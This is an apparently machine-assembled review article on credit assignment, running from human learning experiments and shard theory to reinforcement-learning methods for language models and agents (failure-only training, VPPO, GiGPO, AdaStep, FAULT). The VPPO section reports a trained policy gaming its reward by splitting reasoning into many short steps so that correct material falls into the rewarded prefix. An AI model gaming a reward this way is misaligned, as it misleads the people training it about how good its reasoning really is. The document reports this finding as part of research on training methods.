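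The side still influenced people's choices. When the next two leaves had new colours, people chose the same side again 47% of the time after a reward and 44% after no reward. Three days of practice didn't remove the effect, and by one measure it doubled. People who relied more on the side chose the better leaf less often. The average effect is small, but it shows that knowing the right explanation doesn't completely prevent people from crediting the wrong feature. These were features of visible choices, though, and the effect might differ for irrelevant thoughts.

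The most noticeable candidate doesn't always get the most credit. Moran, Dayan and Dolan (2021), in *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment*, taught 40 participants the favourite animal and vegetable of each of four characters. Choosing a character revealed both favourites one after the other, and each could come with a coin. Sometimes a curtain hid the first favourite, and participants could infer it only after seeing the second.

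Participants gave the hidden item about as much credit as when they could see it, and gave less to the visible second item. Salience alone would predict less credit for the hidden item. Moran and colleagues had expected the extra inference to weaken credit, but no standard theory predicts that only the visible item should lose it. The statistical evidence for that loss is modest (p = 0.045). Still, the experiment shows that people can assign credit to a cause they never saw if they know how the causes are related, which they often don't after a failed chain of thought.

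### Lines of thought that people abandon

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to showing suppression itself. People planned routes of two to eight moves through six linked boxes. Each move gained or lost money, and some large losses led on to large gains. People tended to stop evaluating a route as soon as they reached a large loss, and they continued to do this in two groups where it cost them money. In a third group it cost them nothing, because an equally good route always avoided the large loss.

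Participants could overcome this tendency to abandon routes after a large loss when the routes were short and there was less to work out. The tendency resembles a suppressor more than a censor, since a person has to think of the loss before abandoning the route. Huys and colleagues describe it as a reflex, but it may also be a sensible way to save effort. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) simulated a planner with limited memory, which also dropped routes after large losses because further planning was unlikely to show that they were the best choice. The planner dropped fewer routes when it had more memory.

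*A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (2022) also found that people avoided routes that began with a large loss. The original experiment had linked this avoidance to mild depressive symptoms, but the 2022 experiment found no difference between depressed and healthy people.

Past rewards also influence which options people think of. In nine experiments with 3,972 people, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Generation and Choice Rely on Distinct Forms of Value*, found that the options that came to mind were those that had worked in the past, even when that success was irrelevant to the current problem. People then compared only those few options carefully. This could produce the effect of a censor without a separate mechanism, because an option with a poor record might never come up for comparison. It would also make wrongly assigned blame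 hard to correct, since people can't discover that an option works if they never consider it.

### Shard theory

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how reward shapes what people and neural networks come to value. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, describes a baby who happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The sugar triggers an inborn reward circuit, which strengthens the computations that were recently active. One crude rule would be to strengthen everything active in the last 30 seconds that wasn't active just before then. A shard is a group of such computations that becomes active in certain situations and steers behaviour.

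The reward circuit has no way to separate the computations that found the lollipop from irrelevant ones, so it strengthens both. This "splash damage", as the overview calls it, should mostly fade, because an irrelevant computation is as likely to precede a bad result as a good one. The wizard experiment is consistent with irrelevant computations being strengthened, since people kept giving credit to a side that they knew didn't matter.

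But the argument that splash damage fades applies only to computations unrelated to success. The warning remark consistently accompanies failure, so a circuit that weakened whatever was active before a failure would keep weakening it. To avoid this, shard theory would need to include some comparison between similar situations.

The overview itself raises another objection. People get better at assigning credit as they age, and may recognise a mistake years later without any new reward or punishment. An inborn circuit that responds to sugar lacks the concepts needed for this. One suggestion is that people learn to control which thoughts they dwell on, and avoid some so that nothing can reinforce them. This would be a kind of self-made censor, but the overview concedes that the explanation is incomplete.

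In neural networks, backpropagation after a success weakens any active computation that made the chosen words less likely, so "strengthens whatever was active" is also too simple. The overview reports no experiments, and its author thinks the theory will probably fail.

### Motivated reasoning as misplaced reinforcement

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to believe what is comfortable. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Scott Alexander suggests that it happens when reward and punishment act on the processes that form beliefs. If a lion mauls you, you should become less likely to plan another visit to lion country. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, and if the unpleasantness punished your visual system, you would learn not to see lions.

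Alexander infers that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose actions but mostly leaves perception alone. Some activities fall between the two. A person who suspects that they owe tax feels bad whenever they check, so they learn not to check, and the debt grows. The bad feeling discourages the thought that revealed the problem instead of the behaviour that caused it. A reader called Fox compared this to an organisation that punishes people for bringing bad news because it can't tell them apart from the people who caused the problem.

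Fox also made the most serious objection, which Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Reinforcement learning compares actions available in the same state. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, and an agent has to see the lion to know that it should run. A good reinforcement learner would therefore learn to form accurate beliefs. On this view, people leave tax letters unopened because opening them is itself unpleasant and they underestimate how much harm waiting will do.

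Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but won't sell until retirement. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and no later reward depends on seeing the colour correctly. Yet investors don't start to see red arrows as green, which is a good reason to think that something protects perception from ordinary rewards. Perception may still get some other kind of reward. Another reader proposed that a brain region involved in visual attention gets its own reward for noticing anything scary or exciting, so spotting a lion would count as a success there.

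Some people prefer a social explanation, in which self-serving beliefs survive because sincere people are more persuasive. Alexander accepts that this may explain why motivated reasoning is useful, but it doesn't explain how the brain produces it. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues that the social explanation also fits many cases badly. For example, someone who should go to bed will find excuses to keep playing a video game even when nobody else is around.

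The essay attributes this to two planners in the brain. The short-range one favors continuing the game, and searches for thoughts that will bring the long-range one into agreement. One reader objected that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket without any obvious short-term benefit. Another argued that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, because a mind that searches for thoughts that feel good will discover that it can ignore unpleasant ones.

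These accounts rest on everyday examples, and they could all be partly right. An experiment could distinguish two of them by letting people choose whether to check bad news or ignore it. If avoidance is learned through punishment, it should grow as checking repeatedly brings bad news. If it comes from a short-range planner, it should appear the first time checking threatens something enjoyable.

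## Penalising failed reasoning in language models

Researchers can use language models to test what happens to a mind that learns mainly by suppressing what failed, which Minsky had no way to do. This is possible because a trainer can choose which rollouts the model learns from and which tokens to penalise. The simplest method penalises every token in a failed answer. A more selective method penalises only the tokens from the first error onward and spares the sound steps before it (the good prefix), which is closer to what Minsky's censors do.

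### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied reward and penalty separately in outcome-only training. They trained one copy of a model only on its successes, with a reward of +1, and another only on its failures, with a reward of −1. Both copies trained on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem.

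The tests measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, had these results:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
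| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

On MATH, the failure-only model came within a point of PPO and GRPO on a single attempt, though it never received a reward for a right answer. It was the only trained model in the table that still matched the untrained one at 256 attempts. Success-only training improved the first attempt but made the model's attempts too alike, and with four or more attempts the model solved fewer MATH problems than before training. The AIME results are weaker evidence, since the failure-only model's lead over GRPO at 256 attempts is a single problem.

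Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long "thinking" mode switched off. Failure-only training and GRPO both raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to about 94%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking switched on. Success-only training didn't improve its accuracy.

### What a penalty does to one token choice

Suppose a model's next-token probabilities are 0.6 for a wrong token, 0.3 for the right one and 0.1 for some other token. The model picks the wrong one and the rollout fails.

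The network gives each token v a score z_v and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^{z_v} by the sum of these terms over all tokens. If y is the token the model picked, the derivatives of its probability are

$$\frac{\partial \pi_y}{\partial z_y} = \pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \frac{\partial \pi_y}{\partial z_v} = -\pi_y\,\pi_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

A penalty moves every score against its derivative. The wrong token's score therefore changes in proportion to −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24, the right token's to +0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18, and the other token's to +0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06. A reward for picking the right token would move the scores differently:

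| | Wrong token | Right token | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the update | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Change in score from penalising the wrong token | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Change in score from rewarding the right token | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |

If the scores change by exactly these amounts, the penalty moves the probabilities to about 50%, 38% and 11%. The right token gains the most because the model already gave it three times the probability of the other unpenalised token. If its probability had been 0.001, its score would have risen by only 0.0006. Failure-only training therefore depends on the probabilities the model already assigns, and Zhu and colleagues describe it as refining existing knowledge.

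They attribute the loss of variety under success-only training to the effect shown in the last column. If the other token begins a second valid solution, penalising the wrong token raises the other token's score, whereas rewarding the right token lowers it.

That is true of a single sample, but the two methods have the same average update because rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a baseline. In the example, success-only training would also reward the other token in the 10% of samples where the model picks it. Success-only training's average update would therefore be −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, the same as for failure-only training.

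The difference must therefore come from sampling noise and from details such as clipping. If a model has mastered a problem, failure-only training stops because it has nothing left to penalise. Success-only training still rewards whichever valid solution the model writes, which makes that solution more likely. Over many updates, the other valid solutions can become rare.

### How much weight failures should get

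Performance declined after several hundred updates of failure-only training. Zhu and colleagues avoided the decline by also rewarding successes, at a tenth of the usual weight. With this weighting, Qwen2.5-Math-7B matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH with one attempt per problem, and still solved 96.7% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each.

Their experiments used only Qwen models. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that the result doesn't carry over to every model. They compared training on only successes and training on only failures with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that learns from both. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failure-only training roughly matched DAPO at 32 attempts. With a Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, training on either successes or failures alone made the model worse,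 while training on both improved it.

The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess answers without working them out when it was trained on successes alone. Training on failures alone produced no steady progress, and the model eventually generated garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties keep moving probability from likely tokens to all the others, many of which are irrelevant. In the token example, the penalty raises the other token's score whether that token is a valid alternative or nonsense.

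Both teams got their best results by giving failures more weight than successes, but they disagree about how much more. Tang and colleagues tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best results when successes had half the weight of failures, rather than a tenth. Someone training a different model should probably start closer to equal weights.

### Penalties that lower the probability of correct answers

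A solution that reaches the wrong answer can still consist mostly of correct steps. One model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. A uniform penalty makes every step in that solution less likely, including steps that a correct solution also needs.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They chose questions for which the model's eight rollouts included both right and wrong answers. For each question, they applied a single GRPO update, recorded how the probability of the right answers changed, and then reset the model. Some right answers became barely more likely, and others became less likely. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties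 and kept the rewards, the probability of many right answers rose several times as much.

The questions with the smallest gains had failures that were nearly correct, or that had the right answer in the wrong format. The reason is easiest to see in the network's last layer. Let h be the network's internal state at a point in a correct answer where the next token is y, and let h′ be its state at a point in a failed answer where the next token is y′. A penalty on y′ changes the log-probability of y by approximately

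$$-\eta\,\big[(e_y-\pi)\cdot(e_{y'}-\pi')\big]\,\langle h,h'\rangle$$

Here e_y is a list with a 1 for token y and 0 for every other token, π and π′ are the lists of probabilities at the two points, and η is the size of the update. The last factor measures how similar the two internal states are.

Where a correct and a failed answer diverge, they have the same state but different tokens. With the probabilities from the token example, the square bracket is −0.44, so penalising the wrong token makes the right one more likely. Where both answers contain the same token, at a probability of 0.6, the bracket is +0.26, so the penalty makes the correct answer less likely. A failed answer that is nearly correct diverges from the correct one at few points and shares perhaps hundreds of tokens with it.

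Rewards for the successes usually offset this, but a correct answer can still lose probability if the failures closely resemble it. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) illustrates how much rollouts affect one another. After one GRPO update, the proportions of tokens that became more likely and less likely were about the same in successful rollouts as in failed ones, even though their advantages had opposite signs.

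Penalising failures alone removes the rewards that would otherwise offset wrongful penalties on correct tokens. *TTPO* (2026) describes this problem for a method that applies GRPO only to failed rollouts.

### Reducing the penalty on shared steps

Removing all penalties doesn't solve the problem either. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on successes averaged 39.8% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. They instead reduced the penalty on selected tokens, using a score called the negative token hidden reward (NTHR).

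NTHR multiplies the bracket by the similarity for every token in the group's correct answers, then adds up the results. A high total means that penalising this token would make the correct answers less likely. The trainer shrinks the penalty on any token whose total exceeds a threshold, which is based on how strongly the correct answers support one another. In the primes example, high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all from sound steps.

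In the single-update test, NTHR raised the probability of correct answers more than GRPO or dropping the same number of penalties at random, which is good evidence that NTHR finds the right tokens. The benchmark gains of 0.8 to 2.4 points are less convincing. The largest was for a 3-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 33.9% to 36.3%. The whole rise came from five more correct answers on the 40-problem AMC set, while the model did worse on MATH and on olympiad problems.

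*TTPO* protects correct tokens with less computation. It ranks the tokens in a failed rollout by how unlikely they were, with extra weight where the model was otherwise confident, and concentrates the penalty on the highest-ranked ones. For early training, Tang and colleagues instead recommend increasing the penalty on tokens to which the model assigned high probability. They want to make the model explore, whereas *TTPO* is designed to avoid damaging sound steps. A high-probability token in a failed answer may be a confident mistake or part of correct working, and its probability alone doesn't show which.

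### Collapse in search agents

Likelihood displacement can do much more damage to agents. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over at most three turns. Training with ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four models.

In one run, the probability of correct responses stayed flat at first while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability declined slowly while the reward kept rising, so monitoring the reward alone would not have revealed the decline. The probability then fell sharply, the gradients exploded and the model stopped receiving rewards.

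Failed rollouts increasingly began with a correct search. The team counted a first search as correct if it retrieved the same documents as the search in a successful rollout. By step 140, about 60% of failed rollouts began this way, so penalising failure also penalised a step the agent needed. The probability of the first search fell faster than that of the second step, and the model eventually began to write nonsense in place of the first search.

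The decline accelerates because the same penalty has a larger effect as the model loses confidence. For a single sample, the standard policy gradient changes a penalised token's score in proportion to −(1 − π), without the extra factor of π in the token example. The value of −(1 − π) is −0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and −0.7 for one with a probability of 0.3, so the same penalty moves the second token's score seven times as far. Rewards also have a larger effect as confidence falls, so updates grow in both directions. The paper calls this a "death spiral".

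GRPO's clipping doesn't limit every penalty on failed reasoning. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) points out that if a token from a failed rollout has become more likely since the model wrote it, the penalty grows with the increase and has no upper limit. A few such tokens can then dominate the update for the whole group.

The remedy, LLDS, adds a loss term whenever an update makes an action from an unpenalised rollout less likely. The term applies only to the tokens whose probability fell. A strong enough term prevented collapse in all four models, but one 20 times weaker delayed it by only about 20 steps. Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter base model, and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the instruction-tuned version.

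Those baselines are GRPO's best results before it collapsed, so part of the gain comes from training for longer. PPO, which is more stable on this task, reached 43.1% with the same base model. The success of LLDS also doesn't prove that penalties on good searches started the collapse. Other researchers blame small numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. Keeping the probabilities up might help regardless of what first lowered them.

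### Near-misses also teach the most

Failures that are almost correct are worth keeping. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one add-on to a language model on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To choose an answer, they subtracted the second add-on's log-probability from the first's. Mistral-7B scored 60% before training, 66% with right answers alone and 81% with both.

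Plausible wrong answers helped more than irrelevant ones. For a question about which substance is a compound, "salt water" was more useful than a phrase borrowed from another question. Even answers from an unrelated test brought accuracy to about 70%, so some of the benefit depends little on the content of the mistake.

The questions were multiple-choice with short answers, and the method isn't reinforcement learning. The wrong answers also trained a separate add-on, so they couldn't change the one for right answers. In a long solution that is nearly right, the useful part is the place where it goes wrong, and the rest is mostly correct work that a trainer would want to keep.

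### VPPO: penalising what follows the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed rollouts from the training of a 4-billion-parameter model. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error. The steps before that error made up 34% of the reasoning on average.

They also restarted the model from these prefixes on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On eight problems, all 32 ordinary attempts failed but at least one continuation from a good prefix succeeded. The reverse happened on one problem. However, they sampled 32 continuations from every prefix, so a problem with 32 failed attempts could get up to 1,024 new ones. In the InT experiment, where each starting point got 32 attempts, restarting before the error solved fewer problems than starting afresh.

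Their training method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), works as follows:

1. Ask the model to number its steps, and sample eight rollouts per problem.
2. Give every token in a successful rollout a value of 1.
3. Run a step scorer on each failed rollout, and treat the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error.
4. Give tokens in the good prefix a value of 0.5, and tokens from the first error onwards a value of 0.
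5. Average the values within each rollout, average the results over the group, and subtract this baseline from every token's value.

If the rewarded prefix covers 34% of each failed rollout, the weights are:

| Successes in a group of eight | Successful rollout | Good prefix | From the first error on | GRPO on a whole failure, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +0.33 | −0.17 | 0 |
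| 2 | +0.62 | +0.12 | −0.38 | −0.25 |
| 6 | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.75 |

The main advantage, shown in the first row, is that the model can learn from a group in which every rollout failed. On easy problems, the good prefix is still penalised, but less than the rest of the rollout. Setting these negative weights to zero helped Qwen3-4B, which already follows instructions well, but slightly hurt the two base models.

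The policy learned to exploit the first version of VPPO by splitting long steps into many short ones. This moved correct material out of the step containing the error and into the rewarded prefix. On one algebra problem, a model trained this way used 26 steps where another used four. Liu and colleagues reduced this splitting by leaving the last part of the prefix unrewarded, over a length equal to that of the problem statement. They acknowledge that the method still depends on how the model numbers its steps.

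The final version had the best average over eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

Like the method in the middle column, VPPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that column is the fairer comparison. VPPO's gains over it are 1.0 to 1.5 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the gain comes from one competition set, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 12.9%. The share of AIME problems solved in 128 attempts was also 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points higher with VPPO than with ordinary GRPO. Each training step took only about 1.1 times as long, because VPPO needs no extra continuations.

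Using the scorer to locate errors seems to matter more than merely having one. A rival method that mixed the average step score into each rollout's reward did worse than GRPO on all three models.

### How reliably the scorer finds the first error

Liu and colleagues tested their scorer on 1,700 failed solutions from the ProcessBench benchmark, each with a known first error. They also compared it with OpenAI's o1 model on about 300 failed rollouts from their own training.

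| Scorer's first error | Against the known error | Against o1's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same step | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| Earlier step | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Later step | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| No error found | 4.5% | 3.3% |

The scorer fails to locate the exact faulty step more than a third of the time, but most of its mistakes are cautious. If it places the error too early, VPPO penalises some sound steps, as GRPO would. If it finds no error, VPPO gives no prefix reward. The harmful mistake is placing the error too late, which rewards the faulty step. This happens in fewer than one in ten failures.

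Raising the threshold to 0.9 would reduce late detections to 4.5%, but early ones would rise to 34.4%. The team chose 0.8 using the same benchmark, so the results in the first column may look slightly better than they should. The percentages also do not show whether the late detections are scattered or concentrated on one kind of mistake. If they are concentrated, training would repeatedly reinforce that mistake.

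### The exponential saving and its assumptions

Liu and colleagues prove that rewarding good prefixes can save an exponential number of rollouts. Their setting is a tree with H steps, two choices at each step and only one path to the right answer. The model starts by choosing at random. Up to constant factors, the expected numbers of rollouts it needs are

$$N_{\text{outcome}} \ge \frac{2^H}{\eta H}, \qquad N_{\text{prefix}} \le \frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\epsilon}$$

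where η is the learning rate, α is the value given to the good prefix and ε is the failure rate the trainer will accept at the end.

With 20 steps, about one random rollout in a million succeeds, and the outcome-only learner gets no useful signal until one does. With prefix rewards, half of all rollouts take the first step correctly and are rewarded for it, so the model soon learns that step. Half of its rollouts then take the second step correctly, and it learns the remaining steps in the same way. Penalising whole failures wouldn't help the outcome-only learner, because nearly every rollout fails whether its first step is right or wrong.

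The result is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem that outcome labels can be nearly as good as step labels, because that theorem requires good coverage. Paths in the tree never rejoin, so with 20 steps the coverage constant is about a million and their bound also becomes exponential. VPPO's scorer also supplies information that the final answers don't contain.

The saving should be far smaller in practice. The proof assumes a scorer that never makes a mistake. Pretrained models also do much better than chance. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, 12% of its rollouts succeed, and about two in three groups of eight rollouts contain a success that GRPO can learn from.

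### When to use each approach

Penalising whole failures makes sense when the model already succeeds fairly often and no reliable scorer exists for the task. It needs only a way to check the answer. The trainer should still give some reward for successes. They should also track the probability of correct rollouts alongside the reward, since the search agents' collapse showed up first in that probability. If the failures are mostly near-misses, NTHR is worth trying, but it needs at least one correct answer in the group.

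VPPO is more attractive on hard problems where every attempt in a group fails, provided the scorer is accurate on those problems. So far the evidence for VPPO comes from mathematics. First errors may be harder to find in agents' work. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, Claude often couldn't identify the first error with confidence.

A correct step can also be a poor choice. In the X/Y problem, X succeeds 75% of the time and Y 25%, and neither choice is an error. If VPPO gives the opening a value of 0.5 whenever the rollout fails later, X averages 0.875 and Y averages 0.625. The model still learns to prefer X, but the gap is half as large as with outcome rewards. With a prefix value of 0.9, the gap is only a tenth as large. That may be why VPPO did worse than GRPO at 0.9, although it worked about equally well at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

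Penalties are harder to assign when a reasoning model corrects itself. Suppose a model makes a slip, fixes it and then fails for an unrelated reason 5,000 tokens later. VPPO would penalise the correction along with everything else after the slip. Its experiments capped rollouts at 4,096 tokens, so they provide little evidence about very long chains of thought. SRPO, which restarts from the suspected error and compares the new results, wouldn't directly penalise the correction, but it has to generate extra continuations.

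## Assigning credit across many turns of action

A model solving a mathematics problem writes its whole solution, but an agent writes only part of its transcript, because the environment adds a reply after each tool call. Trainers leave these replies out of the policy gradient and give credit only to the text the agent wrote.

The environment's replies change the credit problem by adding both luck and information. A search that finds the key document is a good step even if the agent later misreads the document. Replies can also bring different rollouts to the same situation, which almost never happens with chains of thought. For example, two agents that search a kitchen in different orders can both reach the same closed fridge.

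### Comparing choices made from the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which Lang Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses these shared states. It samples several rollouts on one task, as GRPO does, finds states that occur more than once among them, and compares what followed each visit. This resembles restarting the agent from that state, but it does not require restoring the environment because the rollouts already passed through the state.

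Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, set out the calculation. If a rollout succeeds at step T, its return from step t is γ^(T−t), where γ is a discount slightly below 1. If it fails, the return is 0. The credit for the action at step t is

$$A = A_E + \omega A_S, \qquad A_S = \frac{R_t - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

A_E is GRPO's advantage for the whole rollout, and ω is a fixed weight. The mean and standard deviation cover all visits to the same state.

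Suppose four rollouts reach the closed fridge and γ is 0.95. In two of them, the agent opens it and succeeds 5 and 10 steps later, for returns of 0.77 and 0.60. In the other two, the agent walks away. One of these succeeds 20 steps later, for a return of 0.36, and the other fails, for a return of 0. The mean is 0.43, so before the division, opening the fridge gets +0.34 and +0.17, while walking away gets −0.07 and −0.43. GRPO would reward walking away in the slow success as much as opening the fridge.

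GiGPO cannot compare actions at a state that appears only once across all the rollouts. It also learns nothing from the results when every rollout fails, because all the returns are zero. When every rollout succeeds, it can still favour the faster ones.

### How far to trust the comparison

The return after a choice also depends on everything the agent does next. Wang and colleagues give a WebShop example in which the agent clicked the correct flavour of meat snack on the same product page in two rollouts. In one, it finished in 8 steps. In the other, it went back to browse more search results and finished in 23. GiGPO assigned the click a credit of +3.33 in the short rollout and −1.51 in the long one.

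In four rollouts of an ALFWorld task that called for a cooled pot, the agent went to a sink and cleaned the pot, which does not cool it. One rollout succeeded through later actions, so cleaning received a credit of +4.13 there and −0.74 in the other three.

These errors would shrink with enough visits to the same state, but a group of eight rollouts contains few. AdaStep therefore replaces the fixed ω with a weight for each state:

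$$w(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s,a)]}$$

Q(s, a) is the average return after action a in state s. The numerator measures how much these averages differ between actions, and the extra term in the denominator measures how much returns vary after the same action. In the X/Y problem, the approaches succeed 75% and 25% of the time, so the variance between them is 0.25², or 0.0625. Dividing this by the total variance of 0.25 gives a weight of one quarter. If X always succeeded and Y always failed, the weight would be 1.

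This weight helps because all states train the same parameters, so reducing the updates from states where luck dominates keeps them from outweighing the updates from states where the choice mattered. It can't make X easier to tell from Y at a given state, because it shrinks the signal and the noise there by the same factor. With AdaStep, the correct click got +1.07 and +0.35, and cleaning the pot got +0.86 and −0.56.

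Averaged over three training runs, AdaStep scored higher than GiGPO for all three models on all three benchmarks. The gains were 2.6 to 5.0 points in ALFWorld's familiar rooms. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, the gain was 9.4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. AdaStep's extra calculation added about 1% to the time spent computing credit.

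Estimating the weight requires at least two different actions from a state and at least two results for each action. When a state has fewer, Wang and colleagues keep the comparison at full strength. When they dropped the comparison in those states, the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld success rate fell from 97.6% to 92.2%, slightly below GiGPO's 92.7%. Keeping these noisy comparisons apparently worked better than dropping them, and AdaStep's lead depends partly on comparisons whose weights it can't estimate.

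### FAULT: diagnosing errors and pricing them

GiGPO does not include any analysis of the agent's mistakes. In *My FAULT* (October 2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues introduce FAULT, a method that has the agent diagnose its own finished rollouts and then penalises the steps the agent cites. FAULT adds these penalties to the reward for the final result.

The agent first has to learn to diagnose errors. For ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol read 2,880 rollouts and their results. For each error, it recorded a label, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program discarded the 4.6% of errors whose quotations didn't appear in the recorded step. The labels became a fixed list of error types, such as searching a place again as if it were new. Zhu and colleagues then trained the agent to write the same diagnoses, and used no outside teacher after that.

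During reinforcement learning, the agent diagnoses each rollout three times. It gets no reward or penalty for the diagnoses, since otherwise it could learn to report fewer errors. The quotation check prevents invented evidence, but an accurate quotation can still come from a harmless step. On 200 held-out rollouts, 81% of the errors the agent reported matched the teacher's by broad type, and the agent found 56% of the errors the teacher had listed. It placed the main error within two steps of the teacher's choice 48% of the time, below the team's target of 60%.

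FAULT then estimates how costly each type of error is. It compares rollouts on the same task and fits coefficients β that best explain which of them succeeded:

$$\Pr(\mathcal{Y}) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{Y}} \beta \cdot x_i\big)}{\sum_{\Gamma}\exp\big(\sum_{i \in \Gamma} \beta \cdot x_i\big)}$$

Here x_i lists the number of errors of each type per step in rollout i, 𝒴 is the set of rollouts that succeeded, and Γ runs over every possible set of rollouts of the same size. For example, if exactly one of two rollouts succeeded, and they made an error with β = −6 on 10% and 30% of their steps respectively, the formula gives the first a 77% chance of being the successful one. The error type with the most negative coefficient gets a penalty of 1, other types with negative coefficients get proportional penalties, and types with positive coefficients get none.

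Comparing rollouts on the same task removes the effect of task difficulty, which made the warning remark look harmful in the earlier example, but it doesn't remove every misleading pattern. An agent that can't find an object can do little except search the same places again, so repeated searching may result from failure as well as cause it. Zhu and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects.

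The initial penalties were also unreliable. The agent's most common error was forgetting which places it had searched, but this error's initial coefficient was slightly positive, so it carried no penalty. FAULT refits the penalties every ten updates starting at update 30, and this error immediately received the largest one.

### From prices to penalties

A rollout's total penalty grows with the number of penalized errors per step. On ALFWorld, where success earns 10 and failure 0, the penalty can't exceed 9, so a successful rollout always scores higher than a failed one. FAULT divides the total penalty among the cited steps according to the penalty weights of their errors, with an extra share for the earliest. The penalties start small, peak during training and fall to zero by the end.

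In one task, the agent had to clean some lettuce, and all eight rollouts failed. GRPO would have provided no learning signal because the eight results were equal. In one rollout, the agent searched five places and then, on its ninth step, went back to the fridge it had already checked. FAULT gave that rollout a penalty of 3.18, with 2.60 on the return to the fridge and 0.58 on a later return to an empty cabinet.

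FAULT also subtracts the group's average, which can give unpenalized steps a small positive score. A penalty of 3.18 over 30 steps averages about 0.11 per step. If the other seven rollouts had similar penalties, the return to the fridge would get about −2.5 in the comparison across the group, and every step without a citation would get about +0.1. The agent later revisited known places at least nine more times without a penalty, so training would slightly encourage those repeats.

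FAULT also assigns penalties in successful rollouts. In one, the agent had to heat a tomato and made three attempts that had no effect. It then examined the tomato, found that it was still cold and corrected its mistake. FAULT put 89% of the penalty on the three failed attempts and 10% on the examination that revealed the failure, which is the same error Fox described in organisations that punish people for bringing bad news.

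### How much signal FAULT adds, and where it lands

On ALFWorld, all eight rollouts had the same result in 59–64% of training groups. Zhu and colleagues call a group usable if its credits differ by more than 5% of the typical spread in groups with mixed results. By that measure, 95% of groups were usable with FAULT, 72% with GiGPO and 41% with GRPO.

The 95% figure is for the diagnostic scores before FAULT scales them. For the penalties it applied, the figure is 84.6%, and in the last 20 updates only 20% of groups had a usable difference in penalties, because the penalties were fading out. A usable difference also isn't necessarily a correct one, since penalties on random steps would make most groups usable too.

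The better evidence comes from checking which steps were penalized most. Zhu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.8-Max, review 300 failed rollouts from FAULT's training and mark the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. They then ranked each rollout's steps by penalty and averaged 1 divided by the marked step's rank, allowing an error of one step. A perfect method would score 1. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 on its own failed rollouts, and random ranking 0.266.

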